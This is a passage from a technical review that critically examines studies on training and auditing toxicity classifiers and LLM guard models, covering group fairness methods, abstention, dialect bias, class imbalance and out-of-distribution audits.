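Fixing some mistakes may require more context rather than a different training objective. Bell and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier for speech on 1,954 English and Spanish clips. When the classifier received only a transcript, its false positive rate was higher for clips that mentioned a group. When it also received the audio, the rate was lower for those clips. Correcting the transcripts by hand made little difference. However, the version with audio had the lowest overall F1 score (a combination of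 precision and recall) of the four systems they compared.

### Better ranking, worse calibration

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, compared three training methods: ERM, reweighting by inverse subgroup size with a cap of 50, and group DRO. Surana took 200,000 comments from CivilComments, 8% of them toxic, and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on 160,000 of them. Surana grouped comments by the first identity they mentioned and their toxicity label. About 91% of the test comments mentioned no identity, and Surana calls these the background.

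ERM performed well on average, with an AUROC of 0.940 and an error rate of 5.35%, but its error rate was about 20 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people than on the background.

The table shows each method's ranking and calibration results on comments about eight identities. The ranking columns give the probability that a toxic background comment scores higher than a benign comment that mentions the identity. A low value means the classifier treats the mention itself as toxic.

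The table's calibration columns give each identity's expected calibration error minus the background's. To compute this error, Surana sorted the scores into 15 equal-width bins, took the absolute gap between average confidence and observed accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of comments per bin.

| Identity | Test comments | Ranking: ERM / reweighting / group DRO | Calibration gap: ERM / reweighting / group DRO |
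|---|---|---|---|
| White | 276 | 0.780 / 0.884 / 0.866 | 0.077 / 0.232 / 0.017 |
| Black | 146 | 0.764 / 0.822 / 0.839 | 0.085 / 0.230 / 0.027 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.823 / 0.910 / 0.894 | 0.061 / 0.092 / −0.014 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.801 / 0.917 / 0.896 | 0.087 / 0.153 / −0.004 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.850 / 0.928 / 0.883 | 0.134 / 0.160 / 0.011 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.912 / 0.972 / 0.938 | 0.032 / 0.049 / −0.008 |
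| Female | 566 | 0.880 / 0.940 / 0.892 | 0.029 / 0.069 / 0.007 |
| Male | 506 | 0.865 / 0.925 / 0.885 | 0.033 / 0.085 / 0.010 |

Reweighting and group DRO both improved this ranking for every identity, and reweighting did best for seven of the eight. But neither method was better than ERM at distinguishing toxic from benign comments about the same identity. They mainly lowered the scores of comments that mention an identity relative to background comments, so benign mentions are less likely to be flagged but toxic ones are harder to detect. The probability that a toxic comment about white people scores higher than a benign background comment fell from 0.948 with ERM to 0.830 with reweighting and 0.855 with group DRO. Overall AUROC also fell slightly, to 0.926 with reweighting and 0.928 with group DRO.

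The theory of weighting predicts a relative shift of this kind. If 8% of background comments and a third of comments about white people are toxic, giving toxic and benign comments equal total weight within each group raises an ideal classifier's logits by 2.4 on background comments but only by 0.7 on comments about white people. The real network didn't match the theory exactly. After reweighting, its scores for benign comments about white people fell on average, whereas the theory predicts that they rise.

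A few of those benign comments instead scored much higher. ERM scored none of the benign comments above 0.99, but reweighting put 3.8% of them (about seven comments) above that threshold, and group DRO put 3.3% (about six) above it. One comment that condemned "Nazi scum in Charlottesville" went from 0.88 to 0.99 with both methods. A system that automatically removes anything above 0.99 would have deleted these comments. With so few comments, the exact rates are very uncertain.

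Expected calibration error on the whole test set rose from 0.013 with ERM to 0.042 with reweighting and 0.134 with group DRO. Reweighting also roughly tripled the calibration gaps between the background and comments about white and Black people. Group DRO nearly eliminated the gaps, but it did so by raising the background error from 0.010 to 0.118. Adding the gaps back to the background error shows that seven of the eight identities were worse calibrated with group DRO than with ERM. The smallest group, comments about Jewish people, improved slightly, from 0.144 to 0.129.

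Penalizing differences between groups' losses carries the same risk, because a classifier can reduce the penalty by doing worse on the groups it handled well. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) penalizes the squared differences but keeps overall error in the objective to discourage this. It reports better balance across groups at similar overall accuracy. However, its classifier detects which group a post is about, not whether the post is toxic.

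Surana's evidence that ERM is badly calibrated for minorities is weaker than it appears in the table. Expected calibration error is biased upward for small groups because confidence and accuracy differ by chance in every bin, and taking absolute values keeps these differences from cancelling. The ERM gaps follow this pattern closely, falling from 0.134 with 83 comments to about 0.03 with 500. The comparison between training methods is more convincing because all three were tested on the same comments.

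Surana tried two corrections after training. The first was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant. Guo and colleagues introduced this method for neural networks in 2017, and it worked well on the moderation models that Hu tested. But for all three of Surana's classifiers, the best constant was 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. In theory, weighting adds a constant to the logits, and temperature scaling can't remove it. Subtracting a constant would be the natural correction, but Surana doesn't report trying this.

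The second correction set a separate threshold for each identity to equalise error rates. With ERM, it reduced the gap for comments about white people only slightly, from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and widened the gap for comments about Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2. The training methods did no better for comments about white people. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, the gap was 21.7 points with reweighting and 20.5 with group DRO.

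Surana considers reweighting the more defensible of the two fairness methods. The study used one small model, and its confidence intervals come from resampling the test comments, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Surana's group DRO also put 83% of its subgroup weight on the background, so it was a poor test of worst-group training. A likely cause is that each batch of 16 comments contained about 15 from the background. The background's weight could then grow at nearly every step, while a rare subgroup's weight grew only when the batch included one of its comments.

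Surana also tested the ERM classifier on HateXplain without further training, and its AUROC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, barely better than chance. Different labels may explain part of the drop. Surana counted only posts labelled as hate speech as positive, but a toxicity classifier would also flag posts that are merely offensive. Surana didn't report this test for reweighting or group DRO, so the experiment doesn't show whether their gains carry over to a new source of text.

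### Deferring uncertain cases

Moderation systems often send cases near the decision threshold to a human reviewer. This is a form of abstention, in which the classifier labels only the cases where its confidence is high. It works if most of the classifier's mistakes are among its uncertain predictions.

Surana found that the average error rate of a classifier trained with ERM fell from 5.35% to 2.41% when it abstained on the 10% of comments it was least confident about, and to 0.75% when it abstained on 30%. Most of the improvement was on the background, however. Even after 30% abstention, the error rate was 11 percentage points higher on comments about white people than on the background. With group DRO, the error rate on the remaining comments rose as the classifier abstained more.

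Surana concludes that group DRO breaks the link between confidence and correctness, but the problem may have a cause that is easier to correct. In an invented example, a classifier gives 900 benign comments a score of 0.15 and flags another 100 comments with a score of 0.99, 40 of which are also benign. Its error rate is 4%. Confidence is the larger of the score and one minus the score, so it is 0.85 for the 900 correct decisions and 0.99 for the flags. If the classifier abstains on the least confident half, it discards 500 correct decisions and keeps all 40 mistakes. The error rate doubles to 8%, even though the classifier ranks comments very well, with an AUROC of 0.98.

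Subtracting 3 from every logit would solve the problem. The benign comments would then score about 0.01 and the flagged ones 0.83, so no decision would change, but the classifier would be least confident about the flagged comments. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of comments would then remove every mistake. Surana's results are consistent with this explanation, since group DRO raised the average scores of benign comments about the three identities Surana examined. Temperature scaling couldn't have helped, because dividing all logits by the same number keeps the comments in the same order of confidence.

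*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested abstention on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI, CivilComments and a chest X-ray dataset. In models trained with ERM, abstention raised average accuracy on every dataset but often widened the gaps between groups. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst. On CelebA, it lowered the worst group's accuracy. In models trained with group DRO, abstention improved accuracy for every group.

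Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which equals the classifier's confidence when it is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. They define confidence as half the absolute value of the logit, so a score of 0.5 has zero confidence. Abstention removes the examples with margins closest to zero. If a group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the classifier is right on 84% of the group and on 96% of the examples with a confidence of at least 1. If the mean is −0.5 instead, accuracy falls from 31% overall to 18% on the confident examples, because the classifier is more confident when it is wrong. For symmetric bell-shaped margins like these, abstention raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

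Worst-group training doesn't have to conflict with abstention. Jones and colleagues' group DRO models had similar accuracy in every group before abstaining, unlike Surana's. Jones and colleagues' CivilComments experiment was also simpler, with four subgroups defined by toxicity and mentions of Christianity. A developer who wants to use both methods should correct any shift in the scores after training, then check how abstention changes the error rate in each subgroup.

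### Dialect in image-prompt filters

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested whether dialect affects filters for text-to-image systems. They started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 benign prompts in standard American English and used GPT-5.4 to translate each into five dialects. The harmful prompts came from a benchmark of risky image requests, and the benign ones from photo captions that GPT-5.4 had expanded with details such as lighting and camera settings.

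They then ran the prompts through three text filters: NSFW-T, an open-source classifier based on DistilBERT; LatentGuard, which compares prompts with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T, false positive rate (%) | LatentGuard, recall (%) | OpenAI, recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 52.4 | 26.9 |
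| Chicano | 43.8 | 45.2 | 28.2 |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3 | 41.9 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 41.7 | 25.4 |

The effect of dialect differs between filters, so no single correction would work for all of them. NSFW-T flagged benign prompts in Chicano English almost three times as often as the same prompts in standard English, but flagged Jamaican ones half as often. OpenAI's service missed slightly more harmful prompts in most dialects. Its recall also fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic.

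LatentGuard's higher recall means that it catches more of the truly harmful prompts, which is what a filter should do, although Kim and colleagues describe this as over-flagging. The more relevant problem is its false positive rate, which also rose in three of the dialects, by up to 4.8 points. OpenAI's low recall even in standard English may partly reflect different policies, because the benchmark counts some requests for logos and cartoon characters as harmful.

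Kim and colleagues tested whether filters react to any unfamiliar text, not just dialect. They added random typos to each standard prompt until its embedding (a numerical representation of its meaning) was as far from the original as the dialect version's embedding was. Across five sets of typos, NSFW-T's false positive rate changed by less than half a point, compared with 28 points for Chicano English. The size of the change in the text therefore doesn't explain the dialect result.

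Something other than dialect could explain part of this effect. One benign prompt about a passenger train went from a score of 0.15 to 0.93 when its Chicano English version described the lights as "all glowing and stuff", a phrase that is informal but not specific to Chicano English. GPT-5.4 may have made the prompts more casual or reproduced stereotypes of the dialects. Kim and colleagues translated the prompts back with a different model and found that the meaning had survived, with the same moderation decision on 98.9% of pairs. But no native speakers checked whether the dialect versions were natural, so the false positive rates may not apply to real speakers.

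### Balanced batches compared with group DRO

Kim and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the gap by training DistilBERT on their own prompts. They varied the share of standard English in a training set of fixed size and trained on each mix with ten random seeds. Each of the twelve subgroups paired one of six varieties of English with a harmful or benign label.

Group DRO used both balanced batches and the worst-group loss. To separate their effects, Kim and colleagues added a third method that used the same balanced batches with the ordinary average loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) and its standard deviation across seeds.

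| Share of standard English | ERM | Balanced batches | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 99.1 ± 1.5 | 99.9 ± 0.2 | 99.95 ± 0.1 |
| 99.0% | 99.5 ± 1.0 | 99.7 ± 0.4 | 99.9 ± 0.2 |
| 99.5% | 84.6 ± 19.7 | 90.8 ± 16.6 | 91.5 ± 17.2 |
| 100% | 68.2 ± 17.3 | – | – |

At 99.5% standard English, balanced batches added 6.2 points to ERM's worst-group accuracy, and the worst-group loss added another 0.7. Kim and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from balanced exposure to the dialects. Balanced sampling also did nearly as well as group DRO on most of the standard benchmarks.

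However, the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. With ten seeds, the standard errors of the three averages range from 5.3 to 6.2 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between balanced batches and ERM is about 8 points, which is larger than the 6.2-point gain. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that balanced batches help, and it gives no sign that the worst-group loss matters.

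The methods differ substantially only in an extreme setting, where dialect prompts make up 0.5% of the roughly 4,150 training prompts. That is about 21 prompts, or two per subgroup, and balanced batches would show each one roughly 500 times. At 99.0% standard English, with about four dialect prompts per subgroup, plain ERM already reached 99.5%.

Such high accuracy from so few examples suggests that the task was unusually easy. Kim and colleagues kept all versions of a prompt on the same side of the training and test split, so the classifier couldn't have memorised the test prompts. But the harmful and benign prompts came from different sources, and many benign ones listed camera settings and image quality, so the classifier could have learned to recognise this style instead of harm. Translation into dialect may have removed some of the benign style, which would explain why the classifier,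 when trained without dialect examples, wrongly flagged benign dialect prompts but missed almost no harmful ones. Harmful and benign requests to a chatbot can be much more alike, so a chatbot filter may need more than a handful of examples per dialect.

### Harm categories as subgroups

No published study appears to have used group DRO to train a classifier whose groups are categories of harm in language-model outputs, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group DRO to language models, but its groups are difficulty levels of reasoning problems.

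The results for identities and dialects may not apply to harm categories. A threat keeps its meaning across dialects, so a classifier can learn much of what it needs to recognise threats in another dialect from examples in standard English. A scam script and instructions for making a nerve agent have much less in common. In the theory of Chatterji and colleagues, examples from a common group help with a rare one only to the extent that the two groups' inputs overlap. Balancing or reweighting should therefore help less with a rare category of harm than with a rare dialect, unless the developer also finds more examples of that harm.

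## Experiments on training with few harmful examples

When harmful examples are scarce, developers can give them a larger share of the training or find more of them. Recent experiments on guard models suggest that a larger share mostly trades precision for recall, as theory predicts. There is little evidence that any particular training recipe makes a classifier better at ranking harmful outputs above harmless ones, partly because few developers have compared their recipe with plain training.

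### Six strategies on one corpus

Mishra and colleagues tried six training strategies on their corpus of 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven LLMs, of which 3.66% were harmful. The strategies were ordinary cross-entropy, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. They trained on 29,710 pairs, about 1,100 of them harmful. Oversampling and undersampling both raised the harmful share to 20%, which means oversampling repeated each harmful pair about 6.5 times and undersampling discarded about 24,000 benign pairs.

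The researchers fine-tuned five classifiers. DeBERTa-v3 and Prompt-Guard-2 are small detectors of malicious prompts, and LAYA is a small decision model. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are guard models with 8 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the strategy the researchers chose for each classifier and its results on 6,998 test pairs, with both the prompt and the response as input.

| Classifier | Chosen strategy | AUPRC before fine-tuning | AUPRC after | Precision | Recall | F1 |
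|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | ordinary cross-entropy | 0.076 | 0.683 | 0.644 | 0.755 | 0.695 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | oversampling | 0.357 | 0.646 | 0.613 | 0.751 | 0.675 |
| Llama Guard 3 | weighted loss | 0.252 | 0.885 | 0.749 | 0.876 | 0.807 |
| WildGuard | oversampling | 0.615 | 0.685 | 0.576 | 0.759 | 0.655 |
| LAYA | focal loss | 0.099 | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.715 | 0.654 |

Fine-tuning improved how well all five models ranked the pairs. Llama Guard was clearly the best, with a 95% confidence interval for AUPRC of 0.84 to 0.93, while the intervals of the other four overlapped. But it still wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the benign pairs. If only 0.01% of pairs were harmful and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 75% to under 1%.

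The results are much less informative about the six strategies. For each classifier, Mishra and colleagues chose the strategy with the highest recall on validation data, and used F1 to decide between strategies whose recall was within 0.02. They set the decision threshold to maximise F1 on the same data.

Recall rises whenever a classifier flags more pairs, so a strategy could win under this rule by raising the scores without ranking the pairs better. The bias would be smaller if the researchers compared the strategies at the thresholds that maximised F1, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they did.

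The validation data was also small, with roughly 190 harmful pairs, so a difference of 0.02 in recall is about four pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because all seven LLMs answered the same prompts. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any LLM, which suggests that the 190 pairs came from only about 60 prompts. Chance could easily have decided some of the choices between strategies, which may be why four different strategies scored best across five classifiers.

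Mishra and colleagues report test results only for each model's best strategy, so we can't tell how much of Llama Guard's 0.885 came from the weighted loss and how much from the model itself. They write that plain fine-tuning doesn't work well at this level of imbalance, yet ordinary cross-entropy was the best strategy for DeBERTa under a rule that favours recall.

### Labels for a rare class

Prompt labels are plentiful, but they are a poor substitute for response labels when harmful responses are scarce. In this corpus, about 22,000 pairs had a prompt labelled malicious, but at most 7% of those pairs had a harmful response. Using prompt labels to train a classifier for harmful responses would therefore add many positive examples, but nearly all of them would be mislabelled. Across all pairs, the prompt labels match the response labels only about half the time, which is barely better than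 chance.

The response labels are uncertain too. An LLM judge labelled the corpus, and two people checked 1,050 of the pairs. They agreed on 92.6% of these, but one marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. These figures imply that both marked 93 pairs, only 54% of the 171 that at least one of them marked. With so few harmful examples, a slightly stricter annotator can remove a large share of the positive class.

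### Natural or balanced proportions

An experiment from Taiwan seems to support leaving training data imbalanced. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to recognise unsafe prompts in Taiwanese usage, including local slang and mixtures of Mandarin and Taiwanese Hokkien. In their main training set, 7.18% of the prompts were unsafe. They compared this set with a balanced one that kept all the unsafe prompts but discarded most of the safe ones, and with a smaller balanced one that left out synthetic examples. The test set had 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts.

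| Training set | Prompts | Unsafe share | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged | Precision | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 16,267 | 7.18% | 125 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.970 |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 50% | 128 | 5 | 0.962 | 0.950 |
| Balanced, no synthetic examples | 1,078 | 49.6% | 130 | 9 | 0.935 | 0.952 |

The counts of caught and flagged prompts follow from the rates reported by Chu and colleagues, who conclude that training on data in its natural proportions helps a classifier avoid false flags.

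A shifted threshold would produce most of this pattern. Going from 7.18% unsafe to 50% multiplies the odds of harm in the training data by about 13. Because reweighting the classes is equivalent to moving the threshold, an ideal classifier trained on the balanced set and used at a threshold of 0.5 flags the same prompts as one trained on natural proportions and used at a threshold of 0.072. Balanced training should therefore catch more unsafe prompts and flag more safe ones, and it did both. Total errors barely changed, from 9 with natural proportions to 10 with the larger balanced set.

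This also resolves most of the apparent conflict with Mishra and colleagues. They selected for recall, which favours strategies that raise scores, while Chu and colleagues put more weight on false flags, which favours natural proportions. Either team could have made the same trade-off between recall and false flags by changing the threshold. To find out whether one training mix is really better, they would have to compare recall at the same false positive rate or the rankings directly.

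Chu and colleagues reported AUPRC, and a shifted threshold can't explain the difference between 0.970 and 0.950. The most likely explanation is that balancing removed about 13,900 of the 15,100 safe prompts, so the classifier trained on much less ordinary traffic. If both versions trained for one pass over their data, the balanced one also received about 73 updates instead of 508. Weighting or oversampling the unsafe prompts would have balanced the classes without discarding data, but the experiment didn't include either. With 133 unsafe test prompts, chance could also explain both the AUPRC gap and the four extra false flags.

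Still, the threshold matters a lot in practice. If 7.18% of traffic were unsafe instead of the test set's 20%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 97% after training on natural proportions and 89% after training on the larger balanced set. A developer who trains on balanced data and leaves the threshold at 0.5 would get many avoidable false flags.

The "natural" rate of 7.18% is also partly a design choice. Chu and colleagues modelled it on an earlier study of chatbot traffic. In their own chatbot data, they found 48 unsafe prompts among 21,012 (0.23%), although they read only the 930 that automatic tools had picked out. The other 621 human-written unsafe prompts came from an internet forum. The safe prompts in the final dataset had low automatic toxicity scores, so the test probably contained few of the borderline cases that cause false flags.

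### Weights and mixtures in recent systems

Other recent systems use quite different weights, usually without testing them against an alternative. Some of these choices follow from the classifier's purpose. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to filter a language model's training text. The classifiers score text from 0 (safe) to 5, and nearly all web text scores 0. They multiplied the loss on every example scoring above 0 by a factor λ, which was 100 for the larger classifiers.

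In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of each unsafe score relative to a score of 0 by 100. Maini and colleagues explain that λ trades overall F1 for recall, which they preferred because they wanted to let through as little unsafe text as possible. Wrongly flagging a web page does little harm here, because they also rewrite flagged pages into safer educational text. The same weight could be a poor choice for a chatbot, where a false flag blocks someone's answer. The paper gives no results for other values of λ, so it doesn't show that a factor of 100 works best.

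Developers can also change the data mixture instead of the loss. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) aimed for a ratio of 5.5 safe to 4 unsafe to 0.5 borderline examples. They also sampled by category across nine kinds of risk, so that common kinds such as discrimination would not heavily outnumber the rare ones. Even after balancing by label and category, only 1.35% of the 811,897 examples in the final set are unsafe prompts that use a jailbreak or another attack technique.

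The finished 4-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 0.878 on public benchmarks, compared with 0.858 for a guard model twice its size. But every version that Liu, Miao and colleagues compared used the balanced data, so they did not measure the effect of balancing itself. They did test a method similar to JTT that gives the model extra training on examples it got wrong in all three attempts, and average F1 rose from 0.860 to 0.864. A further stage trained the model to prefer its correct answers on examples it got right only some of the time, which raised F1 to 0.878.

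### A floor under the benign weight

Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, worried that weighting rare attacks heavily would make a classifier worse at recognising normal use. Lee trained a model made of many small decision trees to sort user sessions into benign use and eight types of attack. The data came from a simulation of a fictional AI company, and about 1.5% of the training sessions were labelled as attacks.

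Lee first weights each class by its inverse frequency, so a class that is ten times rarer gets ten times the weight. Lee then raises the benign class's weight to match that of the most heavily weighted attack class, and takes the square root of every weight to keep a few mislabelled sessions from dominating training. The table shows five of the nine classes in Lee's example of a million sessions.

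| Class | Sessions | Inverse-frequency weight | Final weight | Final weight relative to benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 985,000 | 0.11 | 12.6 | 1.00 |
| Networks of fake accounts | 4,100 | 27.1 | 5.2 | 0.41 |
| Distillation (copying a model's abilities) | 3,200 | 34.7 | 5.9 | 0.47 |
| Jailbreaks | 2,600 | 42.7 | 6.5 | 0.52 |
| Data extraction | 700 | 158.7 | 12.6 | 1.00 |

In unweighted training, every class has a relative weight of 1. Under Lee's recipe, the floor prevents any attack's relative weight from exceeding 1, and most fall well below it (last column). The attacks' share of the total weight drops from 1.5% to about 0.9%. The recipe helps the rarest attacks compared with the more common ones, but it makes the classifier less likely than plain training to call a session an attack.

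This may have contributed to a failure that Lee reports. The classifier ranked jailbreaks and distillation well, with AUPRCs of 0.88 and 0.79, but when it chose the most probable class, it almost never chose either, giving F1 scores of 0.006 and 0.000. Lee attributes this to the large majority of benign sessions, but according to the theory of weighting, the floor would also have roughly halved the odds the classifier gave each attack. Lee calls the recipe a heuristic and doesn't compare it with training on other weights.

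Lee measured the effect of changing the decision rule without retraining. The best rule labels a session benign only if its benign probability is at least 0.95. Otherwise it picks the attack whose probability is highest relative to a threshold tuned for that attack. With this rule, F1 rose to 0.83 for jailbreaks and 0.65 for distillation, and the average over all nine classes rose from 0.295 to 0.489, but F1 for denial-of-service attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.51. The classifier ranked misuse of AI agents very poorly, with an AUPRC of 0.006, and no rule that Lee tried raised F1 for that class above 0.042.

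All these figures come from simulated traffic, and Lee notes that the classifier recovered patterns built into the simulation. But the general point doesn't depend on realistic data. Better thresholds can fix a classifier that ranks a rare harm well, while one that ranks it badly needs different features or more examples.

### Two measured effects of weighting

*StepGuard* (2026) reports one of the few experiments that isolate the effect of class weights. A guard model for AI agents was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the guard produces several verdicts and training reinforces the better ones. Changing the ratio of safe to unsafe samples moved F1 by 1.92 points without weights, but by only 0.74 points with weights based on class counts. The weights made training less sensitive to this ratio, which is useful when a developer can't control it, but the result doesn't show that the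 weighted model was more accurate.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a small classifier for five kinds of harmful text in Polish. Class weights tuned on data like the training set raised the average F1 across categories on that data, but lowered it on Gadzi Język, a benchmark of 520 prompts kept out of training. This is a concern for classifiers that will face unfamiliar traffic, but one of the five categories had only four positive examples in the test portion of the benchmark, so a few prompts could have moved the average a lot.

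### Adding harmful examples

Reweighting examples can't supply information that the training data lacks, so the alternative is to add examples. Chu and colleagues had an LLM without safety training write three unsafe variants of each of 882 safe chatbot prompts. People checked the variants and kept 633, about a quarter.

Adding the synthetic prompts to the balanced training set cut false flags from 9 to 5 but raised misses from 3 to 5, and AUPRC stayed almost the same. The drop in false flags may instead be due to the additional safe prompts, which Chu and colleagues increased from about 540 to 1,170 to keep the classes balanced.

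The test could also hardly detect the benefit they hoped for. They wrote the synthetic prompts because they had so few unsafe prompts from chatbots. The dataset sizes imply that all 633 synthetic prompts went into training, leaving the test with only human-written unsafe prompts. About 93% of those came from the forum, so the test probably had around ten unsafe chatbot prompts.

Most guards built for agents did worse than ordinary guard models on openly harmful requests. *StepGuard* describes adding 1,000 such requests from another dataset to the training data to find out why. The results suggested that a lack of these examples explained part of the gap.

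Górski and colleagues relied more on synthetic data. About 507 of their 1,246 self-harm examples were synthetic, as were 501 of about 4,500 sexual examples and 286 of about 4,250 crime examples. Self-harm was the rarest category and also the hardest to generate. The LLM service's safety filter let through only 14 of 200 self-harm requests, so they assembled prompts from templates of verbs, targets, actions and contexts. These prompts are probably less varied than those real users write.

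They report that the synthetic data and rescaled scores for each category closed the gap with an established Polish guard model on the Gadzi Język benchmark. But they wrote the synthetic prompts to match the benchmark's style, which is mostly commands, and also used the benchmark to select their best model. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the method would work on harms or styles a developer hasn't seen.

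The benchmark is also a poor test for rare categories, because 97% of its prompts count as crime. A classifier that labelled every prompt as crime and nothing else would score 0.910 on F1 pooled across all categories. When Górski and colleagues tuned the thresholds of both systems in the same way, their system had a small but statistically significant lead on this pooled score. Its apparent lead on the average across categories, which gives self-harm as much weight as crime, disappeared.

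## Tests of finished guard models on unfamiliar harms, policies and formats

Outsiders can audit a company's finished guard model, though they usually can't retrain it to see what made it work. An auditor runs the released model on material that its developer probably didn't train on, then compares error rates by category. The audits of identity terms and dialects worked this way. Other audits have used newly written prompts, less common harms, new formats and new policies.

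Audits are useful for finding failures, but they give weak evidence about the causes. Two released guards usually differ in training data, base model, policy and threshold, and any of these could explain a difference in performance. Researchers get better evidence about causes by training their own guard and removing one component at a time.

### New prompts and public ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. For nine of the guards, the table shows the percentage of prompts each classified correctly and the drop, in percentage points, from public to new prompts.

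| Guard model | Public | New | Drop | Drop on harmful prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
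| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |

The last column corrects for the smaller share of benign prompts in the new set. The public set had 800 harmful and 500 benign prompts, while the new one had 135 harmful and only 10 benign. Llama Guard 3 8B passed 97% of all benign prompts but caught only 22% of the harmful ones, so its accuracy would fall on any set with a smaller share of benign prompts. The corrected figures are calculated from each guard's accuracy on all 935 harmful prompts. They are ranges because a guard could have classified anywhere from none to all of the ten new benign prompts correctly.

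After this correction, Llama Guard 3 8B drops by at most 3 points instead of 26. But the three guards that did best on public prompts still lose between 31 and 62 points, far more than the new set's margin of error of about 8 points. A high score on public prompts was therefore a poor predictor of performance on the new ones.

A small drop isn't necessarily a good sign either, since classifying prompts by coin flip would produce no drop. Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B may suit settings where new attacks are likely, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and correctly classified only 66% of the benign ones. The new set has so few benign prompts that a guard that flagged everything would have scored 93%.

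Granite Guardian 3.2 5B got 50% of the harmful prompts wrong but labelled only 12.5% of them safe. Most of its other errors were probably outputs that the scoring program couldn't read as a verdict, rather than misjudgements of harm. In about 11% of its responses, this guard wrote a long conversational reply instead of classifying the prompt, and Nemotron did so in 14%. The practical effect of a missing verdict depends on whether the surrounding system then blocks or passes the exchange.

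Young suggests that developers may have trained their guards on the public prompts, which would inflate the public scores, but acknowledges that the data can't prove this. Contamination probably isn't the whole explanation, because some prompts that had been public for years were still hard to classify. Across all the guards, error rates were 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, but 55% and 57% on two public collections of jailbreak prompts. The new prompts may have been harder, since Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed. A cleaner test would compare public prompts with new ones of the same style and difficulty.

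### Differences between kinds of harm

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test from more than 150 real policies, including platform rules, professional codes and laws. They extracted over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories. For each rule, a language model without safety training wrote examples that broke it, then rewrote them as safe examples on the same topic. The dataset has more than 100,000 examples, about half of them safe. The table gives F1 (%) in five areas for six of the 19 guards tested.

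| Guard model | Messaging | EU AI Act | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2 | 37.0 | 49.6 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 46.7 | 50.4 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 51.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 26.8 |

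Scores also varied between categories within an area, with a standard deviation generally above 10 points. Under Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all guards was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity, a difference that an overall score for social media would not show.

Kang and colleagues plausibly attribute the weak categories to gaps in what developers trained for, but some low scores reflect a difference in policy. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so its score of zero in finance mostly shows that it wasn't built to detect financial harms. The low score still matters to a bank that installs the model, but more training on the same four harms wouldn't help.

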